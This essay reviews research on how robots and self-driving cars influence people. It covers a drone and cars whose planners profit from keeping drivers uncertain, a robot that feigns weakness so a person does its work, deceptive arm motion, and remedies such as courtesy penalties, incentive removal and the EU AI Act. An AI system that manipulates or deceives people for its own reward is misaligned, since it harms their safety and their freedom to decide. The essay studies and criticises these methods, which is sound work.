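The drone again raises the question of misplaced beliefs. Its reward function penalised collisions, so anyone who knew this could have walked ahead with some confidence. If people held back because they thought it might not try to avoid them, they were acting on a doubt that the planner had created to make them hold back. They were partly right, because the drone did hold its course for longer on some crossings. Unlike the tower-building robots that hid their abilities, the drone gained at people's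 expense, since it saved time by making them wait.

Some engineers object to the method too. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, say that relying on unpredictability can be criticised as "a form of strategic dishonesty". They propose that a car commit publicly to a rule for when it nudges forward at an intersection. In their simulation, the car intends to go first in 20% of encounters, and it always nudges forward when it does. It also nudges forward about 22% of the time when it intends to stop. A simulated driver who knows these odds still finds it worth waiting after a nudge, so drivers wait in about 38% of encounters instead of 20%.

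This is more open than hiding the rule, but nearly half of the nudges still come from a car that is about to stop. Drivers would know how often the car bluffs, but not whether it is bluffing this time. The scheme is also open only if drivers have learned the rule, which Peng and colleagues assumed rather than tested with people.

### Weighing influence against trust

In July 2026, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, argued that earlier methods had kept their influence over repeated encounters through erratic behaviour that costs the robot people's trust. Their controller, BAIT, makes that trade-off explicit. It uses the same two layers, but $\phi$ is now a single number for what the driver expects of the robot, from 0 if she is sure it will insist on merging to 1 if she is sure it will give way. The controller estimates $\phi$ from how she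 drives and how the two cars have moved around each other. It then compares 100 possible sequences of actions by their cost:

$$C = \beta\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1 - \beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

$$C_{\text{influence}} = 0.8(1 - H)^2 + 0.2\phi^2 \qquad C_{\text{trust}} = 0.9H^2 + 0.1(1 - \phi)^2$$

$H$ is again the entropy of the driver's belief, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The parameter $\beta$ runs from 0, where only trust counts, to 1, where only influence counts. Before making this trade-off, the controller in effect rules out plans that carry too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. The formulas give these costs:

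| What the driver expects | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will certainly give way | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The robot will certainly insist | 0.80 | 0.10 |

"Trust" in these formulas mostly means predictability, since a car that never gives way scores almost as well as one that always does. The influence cost is lowest when the driver doesn't know what to expect.

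Although $\beta$ could take any value, the mixed version that Mun and colleagues tested only switches between 0 and 1. It tries to influence the driver when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded, or when the driver seems confident that the robot will give way. Otherwise, it builds trust.

Thirty people drove in a simulator against a trust-first version of the car, the mixed version and an influence-only version, with 20 merges for each. They then rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. The statement used to measure trust was about whether the car would behave safely.

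| Median rating | Trust-first | Mixed | Influence-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The trust-first car lost influence as people learned that it would give way. The mixed car held people back significantly more than the trust-first car did (p < 0.01), and about as much as the influence-only car did (p = 0.811 for the difference). People also trusted it significantly more than the influence-only car (p = 0.0128), and Mun and colleagues present this as a successful compromise. But its trust rating of 3 is on the distrustful side of the scale, and people felt as uneasy beside it as beside the influence-only car.

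The participants did not drive against the earlier controllers either. Mun and colleagues used their influence-only version as a stand-in because it had slowed simulated drivers about as much as a version of the 2022 method did. The ratings therefore support their criticism of earlier methods only indirectly.

Their simulations also included a car that was predictable and assertive. It had no more influence than the trust-first car, so they concluded that a robot loses influence because it is predictable, not because it has a reputation for giving way. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain about the car and aggressive when sure of it, whether they expected it to give way or go first. Real drivers may well give way to a car that they know will take its turn.

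Finally, the researchers ran the mixed controller on a small electric vehicle, which merged ten times in front of a human-driven vehicle. The human driver consistently yielded. This shows that the controller can run in real time on a real vehicle, but it provides little evidence about trust on public roads.

### Lost performance or regained control?

The engineers who build these planners treat a robot's fading influence on people as lost performance. If people stop making room, the robot's merges fail and it finishes its task later. Mun and colleagues want to keep people from "settling into a lazy or low-effort response pattern" and say that people exploit a robot when they learn it will yield. There is also a safety argument, since a driver who has learned to race past a merging car is more dangerous than one who brakes for it.

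Someone concerned with autonomy can see the same results as people regaining control. The participants in the first study had worked out how the car behaved and used that knowledge to get where they were going. The car's actions were meant to slow them down, so passing it on the highway was not unfair. They took a known influence into account when they decided, which Susser and colleagues think people cannot do when the influence is hidden.

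On this view, a robot that stops people from learning how it behaves is more troubling than one that merges in front of them once. The merge limits a driver's options for a few seconds, while unpredictable behaviour undermines her ability to understand the robot. *Responsible Personalisation* supports this reading with its warning about design goals. Designers who make compliance an objective have put influence ahead of the person's interests before anyone uses the robot.

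The objection is to the drone's reward, which rose as people became less certain, not to modelling how people learn. The teaching robot built by Tian and colleagues also modelled how people learn, but its reward rose as their understanding of the arm became more accurate.

But regained control isn't always worth protecting. If the car is meant to keep drivers to a safe speed, a driver who learns to get round it may have recovered only the freedom to speed, at other people's risk. Respecting her autonomy requires not misleading her about the car, but it doesn't require letting her drive dangerously.

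### When people take advantage of a cautious robot

The engineers' best reply is that people who learn a robot's habits often use them to take what isn't theirs. Drivers' motives are unclear in recordings of Waymo cars, but Cooper, Lee and colleagues observed this behaviour directly in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). In their online game, a participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The cautious version of the car backed off the bridge whenever somebody drove at it.

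Of the 18 people who played against this car, 16 forced it to give up its turn at least once, and all 16 did it again. One noticed that the car would reverse and wrote, "I used it to my advantage." Only 32% of the group called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's fair.

Another 37 people played against a car that retaliated. If someone took its turn, the car crossed the bridge slowly in the next round, so the person could earn at most about two cents. It then went back to normal if the person didn't take its turn again. Of the 31 people who took its turn at least once, 14 never did so again, a significant difference from the first group (p = 0.0016). In this version, 73% called their own driving fair, and 85% still called the car's fair.

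This car kept its influence because people understood what it was doing. It honked when it lost its turn and throughout the round in which it retaliated, and Cooper and colleagues found informally that without the horn people didn't understand why it was behaving that way. The method is still a threat, but people could predict what the car would do and avoid the penalty by waiting their turn. On a real road, the car would also have to recognise the same driver later, and punishing that driver would delay anyone queuing behind them.

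The experiment also shows why defending a robot's turn is different from maximising its reward. The researchers calculated that the car's most rewarding policy was to take the bridge first every time, even when the other driver had the right of way, but they chose not to use that policy.

Not everyone exploits a cooperative machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States, who played one-off games for money against a person or an AI program. In one game, the second player could return the first player's cooperation or take a larger sum and leave the first player with nothing. Americans cooperated 75% of the time with a person but only 34% with an AI program. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, which was not a significant difference. Japanese players who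 exploited the program also reported more guilt than Americans who did (2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

These were single decisions on a screen, so they can't show how people in either country would treat a delivery robot they met every morning. But they are evidence against designing every robot on the assumption that people will take advantage of it. Making a robot unpredictable as a precaution also misleads people who would have let it take its turn anyway.

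The risk that people will exploit a robot is therefore a better reason to make it firm than to make it unpredictable. A car that reliably goes when it is its turn and yields when it is someone else's would leave drivers little to exploit, and they would lose nothing by understanding how it behaves. None of these studies tested such a car with real people over many encounters. The trust-first car yielded too readily, and the others kept their influence by leaving people unsure or by punishing them.

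## Can people notice, resist or consent to a robot's influence?

A driver who meets the same robot car a dozen times can work out how it behaves and adjust, while someone who meets a robot once has to decide on the spot whether to go along with it. In several experiments most people went along with the robot, but few of these studies tested whether they had noticed the influence. Whether they noticed matters if, as Susser and colleagues hold, manipulation has to be hidden.

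### Encouragement, emergencies and group pressure

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) had 180 psychology students play a gambling game on a computer. Each press of the space bar inflated a balloon and added a penny to the student's winnings, but the balloon could burst and wipe out the money for that round. Students could cash in at any point before that and move on to the next of 30 balloons. A third of them played alone and a third beside a silent humanoid robot. For the rest, the robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" if they cashed in before 50 pumps or burst the balloon.

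The silent robot made little difference. With the encouraging robot, the median number of pumps was 1.23 times as high as for students playing alone, and the median number of burst balloons was 1.38 times as high. These students also earned about 20% more, because the robot was giving good advice. The chance of a burst was 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on. A player who planned to stop after $n$ pumps could therefore expect to win, in pence per balloon,

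$$\frac{n(128-n)}{128}$$

This comes to about 23 pence for 30 pumps, 30 pence for 50 and 32 pence for 64, which is the best place to stop. A robot that got a cautious student to go from 30 pumps to 50 made her take more risk but also raised her expected winnings.

The robot spoke aloud, so the students almost certainly noticed that it was urging them on. Hanoch and colleagues asked the students how willing they generally were to take risks and what they thought of the robot, but don't report asking whether it had changed how they played. Some may have followed the advice because they judged it sensible, while others may have kept pumping without thinking about the robot at all.

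In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, in some cases after going into the wrong room and driving in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When each volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

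In the main experiment of Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), all 26 people followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly. The researchers also tried variations, such as telling people the robot had broken down. Across all the experiments, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World. According to the paper, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

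These volunteers knew that they were following a robot, but nobody established why they followed it. The researchers suggested that it had become an authority figure under time pressure. They also offered more ordinary explanations, listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The volunteers may have realised that they were in no danger, for example, or have followed the robot out of politeness or to finish the experiment. Someone who follows a robot to be polite understands her own behaviour quite well, while someone who assumes that an official guide knows where the fire is has made an understandable mistake about the robot.

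Group pressure gave a different result for adults. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 test, in which participants say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The task is easy, but participants answer last, and in 12 of the 18 rounds everyone before them gives the same wrong answer. Among 60 adults, three people working for the researchers made participants significantly less accurate in those rounds (p < 0.00001), but three small humanoid robots had no detectable effect (p = 0.48). With only 20 adults in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

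Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. In rounds where the robots were wrong, the children were significantly less accurate with them than alone (p = 0.002), and 74% of their errors repeated the robots' answer. The study didn't test the influence of other children, so it doesn't show whether robots sway children as much as friends do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots.

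A child who repeated the robots' answer may have known it was wrong. Asch's test was meant to detect this kind of conformity, in which people agree with a group to fit in. But the children answered aloud, so Vollmer and colleagues couldn't distinguish those who doubted what they saw from those who didn't want to disagree. Having some children write their answers privately might have separated the two, since adults who do this tend to resist the group.

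### What people say about it afterwards

Two newer studies did ask young people about the robot's influence. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 Italian schoolchildren aged nine to 14 played a miming game in groups of four. A small robot on the teacher's desk led the game and performed two of the four actions oddly. To cheer, for instance, it slowly raised one arm and said "hurray" in a flat voice.

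The children copied the odd gestures, fully or partly, in 43.8% of cases. The researchers read this as reluctance to follow the robot, which seems to conflict with the results for younger children. But the children had made those gestures only 21.5% of the time before they saw the robot make them, which suggests that the robot had some influence. Miming to music is also a poor test of whether a child will abandon a correct answer.

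When the researchers asked the children whether they had imitated the robot, 70% said yes and another 22% said sometimes. This seems exaggerated, but a "yes" wasn't exactly false, because nearly all of them had matched the robot's ordinary gestures. They may also have given the answer they thought their school wanted. The robot's influence could spread indirectly. When the child who moved first copied an odd gesture, about 71% of the others did the same. One of those others might truthfully say she was copying her friend, without knowing that the gesture came from the robot.

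In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 Swedish students with an average age of 16.5 each worked through a geometry problem with a talking robot head, whose lines a researcher secretly selected. In the last part, the robot insisted that one angle was four times as large as another, although a theorem the students had learned in class showed that it was twice as large. All the students showed that they knew the right relation or how to find it, all but one of them before the robot disagreed. Three accepted the robot's answer at once, 11 gave in after a debate and eight held out.

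Most of the 11 knew that the robot had persuaded them. When asked whether it had, they averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 among those who held out. But they did not yet know that the robot's answer was wrong or that the researchers had planned the disagreement. People can therefore notice that a robot has changed their minds and still be unable to protect themselves, because they can't tell that its argument is bad.

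Students who considered themselves good at mathematics resisted more, and those who often used AI chatbots resisted less. The study had only 22 students from a single class, so these findings are only leads for further research, which is how González-Oliveras and colleagues present them.

The results for adults and teenagers are easier to reconcile if we separate group pressure from information. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* summarises earlier research as showing that machines reliably sway people who treat them as a source of information, especially when a task is hard or time is short, but only sometimes make people conform to fit in. An adult can see for herself which line is longer, but she can't see where a fire is, and a student in the middle of a debate may no longer be sure of a theorem.

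### Feeling free and being free

Researchers can ask how free people felt instead of what they did. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), at RWTH Aachen University, reviewed this work in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*. They found only 22 studies published between 2011 and early 2024, which fell into two groups with little overlap.

One group of studies measured autonomy with questionnaires. Most of them drew on self-determination theory, which defines autonomy as the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's own values. The other group studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Five of these studies measured it indirectly through intentional binding, people's tendency to perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when the action is voluntary. A participant presses a key, hears a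 tone shortly afterwards and estimates the time between them. If she judged a 500-millisecond gap to be 400 milliseconds when working alone but 450 beside a robot, researchers would infer that the robot had weakened her sense of agency.

None of the 22 studies tested whether the two measures are related, and neither measure directly shows whether a person decided for her own reasons. She can feel fully in control of pressing a key even when someone else has steered her into pressing it.

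Glawe and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants looked at a humanoid robot, which then met their gaze or looked away. Their sense of agency was significantly lower when it looked away, although their own action had triggered its response in both cases. A designer could presumably use eye contact to make people feel more in control without giving them more control. Similarly, participants in Losey and Sadigh's pendulum study thought they understood the robot that misled them about as well as the one that didn't.

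People can also feel less free when a robot is more open. In another experiment, a delivery robot displayed the path it predicted an approaching pedestrian would take. Nobody told participants to follow this path, but they felt pressure to do so, and their sense of agency fell. It rose when the robot displayed its own intended path instead. A robot that did not display its prediction but still planned its movements around it might influence pedestrians just as much without making them feel pressured. A study of felt agency would then favour the less open robot.

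These measures are still useful because feeling pressured is unpleasant and frustrated autonomy predicts poorer well-being. But a high score is weak evidence that a robot hasn't reduced someone's autonomy, particularly when its influence is hard to notice. Most of the studies were also short, and none involved a self-driving car.

### Why telling people may not be enough

One response to hidden influence is to tell people about it and let them decide whether to accept it. In medicine and research, this is called informed consent, and it requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. A patient who signs a form for "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will remove a whole organ has not given informed consent.

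Berzuk argues that social robots make this standard very hard to meet, even when their makers are honest. The first difficulty is with understanding, because telling people that a robot's social cues trigger their instincts doesn't switch those instincts off. People also grow attached to film characters they know aren't real.

Second, people may not act on what they know. In an experiment that Berzuk discusses, researchers told participants that they could stop at any time, then had a robot supervise them in a dull task. When participants tried to stop, the robot pressed them to continue, and nearly half obeyed. Many believed that it was broken or mistaken. Some said they had obeyed partly because they didn't think it could respond to anything unexpected, so they saw no point in reasoning with it.

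This doesn't show that nobody can consent to dealing with a robot. More than half of the participants did stop. People also give in to pushy human salespeople, and we don't conclude that all their purchases are involuntary. Some of the problems Berzuk describes also come from missing information. A robot might close its eyes, as if to stop watching, while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. Its owner could make a much better-informed decision if somebody told her where the camera was.

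The argument is stronger against companies that treat disclosure as sufficient. Berzuk recommends making a robot's pretences as transparent as possible and limiting them to things with little bearing on the person's decision. A friendly face on a robot that clears restaurant tables would probably be acceptable. If the robot also sold desserts, its smile would bear directly on the customer's decision.

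Self-driving cars raise a different problem, because nobody asks other drivers whether they want to deal with these cars at all. A driver who brakes when one merges in front of her isn't responding to a friendly face, and she can know why she braked without understanding the car's planner.

### Owners, workers and bystanders

A robot's owner is in the best position to consent. She can find out about the robot before buying it, choose which kinds of influence to allow and switch it off. But many companies offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Berzuk gives the example of a parent whose autistic child might benefit from a robot. The parent may feel obliged to accept whatever the contract says, though the child will be the one who spends time with the robot.

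Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, points out that the main benefits of fully self-driving cars, such as free time on the journey and mobility for people who can't drive, require passengers to give up decisions about how the car behaves in traffic. These include when to slow down and when to let somebody else go first. Passengers can consent to this only for themselves, not for other people on the road, such as someone the car cuts in front of.

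Workers usually meet a robot because their employer has bought it. They may know a great deal about it and still be unable to refuse, since refusing could cost them their job. The studies that Glawe and colleagues collected give a mixed picture of how this affects them:

- Hotel and tourism employees in China whose jobs involved service robots reported more autonomy.
- Another study found that robots reduced workers' autonomy in repetitive, monotonous jobs but had positive effects alongside social or computer-based tasks.
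- In Finland, people in workplaces without robots were more likely to have their need for autonomy satisfied.

These studies are mostly about the effects of having robots at work, not about robots that plan their actions to influence people. Suppose a robot arm handed over parts slightly faster each week. The people working beside it might speed up without deciding to, and if they hadn't noticed, they might not report any loss of autonomy.

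Even if workers had no say in buying a robot, their employer could at least let them adjust it, which would give them some control. In one survey of people who had worked with such robots, respondents reported more autonomy overall when the robot helped on request than when it helped constantly or not at all. Younger workers, however, reported more autonomy when the robot didn't help, so no single setting would have suited everyone.

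Bystanders haven't agreed to a contract and can't change the robot's settings. Diners in the Caltech cafeteria could at least read a warning on the door and eat elsewhere, but a driver can't inspect every car on a motorway and choose another road if she dislikes its planner. Sadigh and colleagues' car probed eight people who had volunteered for an experiment, whereas a company that probed drivers on public roads would be doing it to people who had never heard of the practice. Robots could not drive in traffic if every influence required consent.

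### Do robots meet the conditions that excuse human drivers?

No human could drive in traffic on those terms either, because drivers influence each other all the time without asking permission. I think we accept this because drivers share norms about whose turn it is and can hold each other to account.

Robots can at least partly meet the first condition. A car that takes its turn at a four-way stop is using a convention that other drivers know and can use themselves. The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained in simulation did not use such a convention, since they had developed their own. A car that makes itself unpredictable to keep its influence meets the condition even less well, because a shared norm is useful only if people know what to expect from each other.

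Mutual accountability is harder. According to Berzuk, people expect anyone they deal with to be roughly as vulnerable and open to influence as they are, but social robots are meant to influence people without being open to influence in the same way. This is only partly true of driverless cars. A Waymo responds to a driver who pushes in, but it doesn't respond to an angry look unless its designers have trained it to recognise one, and an empty car has no passengers who could be hurt in a crash.

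When a human driver cuts in, the driver behind can honk at him, and the police can stop him. An empty robot car has nobody in it to feel embarrassed, explain the manoeuvre or accept a ticket. In other ways, a robot is easier to hold to account than a person. Its sensors can record the whole encounter, and engineers may be able to read the reward function behind the manoeuvre, whereas nobody can inspect the motives of a motorist who has driven off. But the company keeps those records, so they help the driver who had to brake only if she or a regulator can obtain them.

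The comparison with human drivers therefore excuses some kinds of influence better than others. A robot that edges forward when its turn comes needs no more permission than a person would. But the comparison doesn't excuse braking in front of a stranger to test whether she is paying attention, because drivers don't accept that from each other.

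## How can a robot's influence be limited?

Other drivers have no chance to give informed consent to a robot car's influence, so the car's designers or the law must protect them. The simplest way for a designer to do this is to give the other driver's interests some weight in the car's objective.

### Courtesy

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* does this with a penalty for making another driver worse off. The paper works with costs, which the robot tries to keep low:

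$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda \cdot \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

The first term, $C_R^{\text{self}}$, is what the robot would minimise if only its own trip counted. $C_H$ is the other driver's cost under the robot's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost she could have had if the robot had behaved differently. The courtesy weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference between $C_H$ and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ matters.

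In the earlier merging example, merging raised the robot's score by 2 and lowered the driver's by 1. With a courtesy weight of $\lambda$, the robot's score for merging is $2 - \lambda$, so it merges only if $\lambda$ is below 2. Courtesy also makes the robot more careful when the driver might be distracted. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it merges only if the chance of distraction is below 9%, compared with 17% without courtesy.

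The robot gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than under the alternative. The researchers based this on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They concluded that a robot should give more weight to avoiding inconvenience to people than to doing them favours.

They tested the idea in simulation, on a road one tenth of normal size. A car with no courtesy squeezed in front of the human driver and made her brake. As the weight on courtesy rose, the car left a larger gap and she braked less, until she could keep her speed. When she started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her instead. At an intersection, the courteous car waited for her to pass before turning left, while the car with no courtesy turned at once and made her brake.

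The researchers also looked for courtesy in human driving. They took 153 recorded lane changes from Interstate 80 in California and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit two cost functions to 100 of them, one with the courtesy term and one without. They then used both to plan the other 53 lane changes. The cost function with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is reasonable evidence that the term captures something about how people drive, because the 53 lane changes were not used in the fitting, where an extra term nearly always helps. It is weaker evidence about drivers' motives, because someone may leave a large gap to protect their own car, though both cost functions already included a term for the distance to nearby cars.

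A designer could copy the weight that best fits human drivers. The researchers doubt that this is the right target, since people may not drive as we want robots to drive. They suggest that a car could be more courteous than a person, particularly when it has no passengers, but they don't have a method for choosing the weight.

### Worse off than what?

The formula also doesn't specify which alternative the robot's plan should be compared with. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* tests three, in which the robot is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as it was. The choice made no difference in the merging and left-turn simulations, because the driver would have kept her speed in all three cases.

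The choice of comparison did make a difference when the human was turning right and the robot was driving straight towards the junction from her left. In one comparison, the robot's influence was measured against what would have happened if it had carried on as it was. She would have had to slow down then anyway, so the robot received no penalty for going first, and it did so. Under the other two comparisons, it gave way.

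The choice matters at least as much in the plate game, where a robot pretends that it can carry only one plate at a time. The person then scores 2. Without a robot, they would fetch all four plates themselves and also score 2.

| Comparison | What the robot does at the junction | Penalty for the plate trick, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | Gives way | 0 |
| The most helpful robot possible | Gives way | 2 |
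| The robot carries on as it was | Goes first | 0, if it was standing idle |

Comparing the robot's effect with what would happen without a robot protects a driver, who would otherwise have had a clear road, but not someone who bought a robot to help around the house. If the comparison is with the most helpful robot instead, a courtesy weight of just over 0.2 is enough to stop the trick, because the robot gains only 0.4 points by using it.

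The "carries on" comparison has another weakness. The planner recalculates ten times a second, each time taking the car's previous action as the alternative. Once a car is drifting over the line, the alternative is to keep drifting, and a car that is already blocking a lane incurs no extra penalty for staying there.

Courtesy to one person can also lead a robot to influence another. In one simulation, the robot had to use the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. With a high courtesy weight, it first backed up to block the car behind it, so that the oncoming human driver could pass undisturbed. The researchers treated the blocked car as another machine and acknowledged that the manoeuvre might not be practical on real roads. If that car had a person in it, the robot would be obstructing them for the oncoming driver's benefit. The researchers regard courtesy to many people at once as an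 unsolved problem.

Finally, the courtesy term depends on how much the driver loses, not on how the robot influenced her. A car that fakes a steering fault from far away may only make her ease off the accelerator. It would then receive a smaller penalty than a car that signals honestly and merges at close range.

### Penalising any change in behaviour

A stricter rule would penalise the robot for changing what people do, whether or not the change makes them worse off:

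$$R_R - \lambda \cdot D\big(\text{behaviour with the robot},\ \text{behaviour without it}\big)$$

Here $D$ is some measure of the difference between the two. A large enough $\lambda$ would stop the car that fakes a fault and the car that blocks a lane. It would also stop a car that signals and waits for somebody to let it in, because persuading a driver changes her behaviour just as tricking her does. A robot that warned a pedestrian about a hole in the pavement would incur the penalty too.

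The rule also needs an estimate of how people would behave without the robot, which nobody can observe while the robot is there. Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. The simplest baseline is how the person was at the start, but people change anyway, and a news service that left its readers' beliefs unchanged would be useless. Some researchers try to estimate how a person would have changed without the system. Others have designers specify which parts of a person's state are "delicate", such as beliefs or moods, and how those would naturally develop.

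On a road, it isn't even clear what "without the robot" means. Suppose a driver slows from 30 metres per second to 26 when a robot car merges in front of her. If the space would otherwise have been empty, the robot has cut her speed by 4 metres per second. If the robot's passenger would otherwise have driven an ordinary car into the space, and the driver behind would have slowed to 27, the robot has cut her speed by only 1. Both comparisons are sensible, but the first gives a penalty four times as large.

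The baseline also shifts as people get used to robots. Recordings of today's traffic in San Francisco include drivers who have adapted to Waymo cars. If a company updated its baseline every year, it could change how a whole city drives in steps small enough to incur almost no penalty. But if it never updated the baseline, it would be comparing today's drivers with people who had never seen a robot car.

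### Removing the incentive

Rather than penalising influence, a designer can try to leave the robot with nothing to gain from it. Carroll and colleagues look for such gains with the cause-and-effect diagrams described earlier, known as causal influence diagrams. Arrows lead from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to the system's score. For the merging car, one chain of arrows is:

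$$\text{car edges over} \rightarrow \text{driver brakes} \rightarrow \text{gap opens} \rightarrow \text{car's score}$$

Edging over also affects the car's score through the car's own position, without involving the driver. The other path, through her braking, gives the car what researchers call an instrumental control incentive. This means only that influencing her could raise the score, and a poorly trained car might never learn to do so.

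A designer can limit a car's influence on other drivers by restricting what the car can do. For example, a car that may not leave its lane until a gap exists can't open one by edging over. Alternatively, the designer can leave the car able to influence a driver but make its planner assume that its actions have no effect on the driver. Carroll and colleagues call this hiding the incentive. Older planners that treat other drivers as moving obstacles make the same assumption, although their designers were probably simplifying the problem rather than protecting anyone.

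Planners that ignore how people react to the robot can leave a car stuck in heavy traffic. In the Caltech cafeteria, the robot had far more unsafe runs when it predicted each person separately than when it expected people to make room. Ignoring these reactions also hides the incentive to influence people from the planner without removing the influence. People still step aside for the robot, but its planner can't foresee this, so it can't avoid the effects that harm them.

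A more selective cut may cost much less. The diagram for the plate trick is:

$$\text{robot brings one plate} \rightarrow \text{person thinks it is weak} \rightarrow \text{person fetches the rest} \rightarrow \text{robot's score}$$

One way to limit a robot's influence is to have its planner assume that the person already knows the robot's objective and that nothing the robot does can change what the person believes about it. Losey and Sadigh tested this "conservative" planner, and with it the robot carries all four plates at little loss to itself. A car's planner could likewise account for a driver's braking while ignoring any benefit from misleading her about the car's steering.

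Even this cut would remove some good influence. The robot arm that taught people how it moved did so by changing their beliefs about it, which a planner that ignored people's beliefs could not have done. To keep such influence, designers would have to cut the path only where the belief is false, so the planner would need to represent what is true as well as what the person thinks.

The diagram can also be difficult to draw. Someone has to decide whether to treat a person's beliefs and preferences as separate items, and a trained network may not separate them. Carroll and colleagues also warn against looking only at a system's objective, since a system trained to imitate people may copy manipulative behaviour that the objective never rewarded.

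How far ahead a system plans may also matter. A recommender system can't get someone addicted in one step, but it might over thousands. A car that plans a few seconds ahead gains nothing from building a reputation for recklessness, while one that maximises its reward over a hundred encounters might. Shortening the planning horizon is therefore a simple safeguard against influence that builds up slowly, but it doesn't stop a car from forcing its way into a lane.

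### Motion that people can read

A robot can also move in a way that shows people what it is about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa set out the mathematics in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). They call motion legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently work out the robot's goal from it. Predictable motion, by contrast, is what people expect from a robot whose goal they already know.

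Suppose the watcher assumes that the robot moves fairly efficiently. If $V_G(x)$ is the lowest cost of getting from position $x$ to goal $G$, the watcher's belief after seeing part of a movement is roughly

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\, \exp\big(V_G(\text{start}) - V_G(\text{now})\big)$$

A goal seems likelier the more progress the robot has made towards it. The robot then chooses the path with the highest value of

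$$\sum_t w_t\, P(G_{\text{true}} \mid \text{path up to } t)$$

with larger weights $w_t$ early in the movement, so that people can tell its goal sooner.

For example, a robot hand might have two cups 50 centimetres in front of it, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. Its target is the right-hand cup. Each 10 centimetres of movement carries a penalty of one unit, and the watcher at first thinks both cups are equally likely to be the target.

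| First 20 centimetres of the movement | Watcher's belief in the right-hand cup | Extra distance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right-hand cup | 56% | None |
| Swings out to the right | 66% | 6% |
| Swings out to the left | 34% | 19% |

Swinging out to the right is inefficient, but it reveals the robot's goal sooner because it would make little sense if the robot were reaching for the left-hand cup.

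The last row shows how a robot can use the same formula to deceive. If a designer replaces $G_{\text{true}}$ with a decoy, the robot looks for the path that best convinces people it is going somewhere else. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa showed how to generate such paths in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), along with movements that make both goals look equally likely for as long as possible. They had harmless uses in mind, such as making a robot more fun to play against. Someone watching can't tell deceptive motion from legible motion until the hand turns, but an inspector who can read the objective can check which goal is in the formula.

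Legible motion counteracts the planners that kept their influence by keeping people uncertain, and it gives people more time to react. If a driver is closing on a merging car at 5 metres per second, each extra second of warning leaves her 5 more metres to brake in. But motion can reveal only where a robot is going, not how much it could have carried or whether it would back off if a driver held her speed. A car can still force its way into a lane while moving legibly, and a driver who recognises the threat sooner may give in sooner.

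### What EU law prohibits

Designers can leave out all of these limits unless the law requires them. The European Union has a law aimed directly at manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published the same month, divide it into four conditions:

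1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. They must noticeably weaken a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

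All four conditions must hold, and the technique must plausibly be the cause of the harm. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second condition covers a broad range of techniques. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or the person's situation, and they needn't be hidden. The Act also covers people who know that a system is trying to influence them but can't resist. It therefore fits the case of the daughter who gives in to her father's obvious guilt trip better than an account based on hidden influence does.

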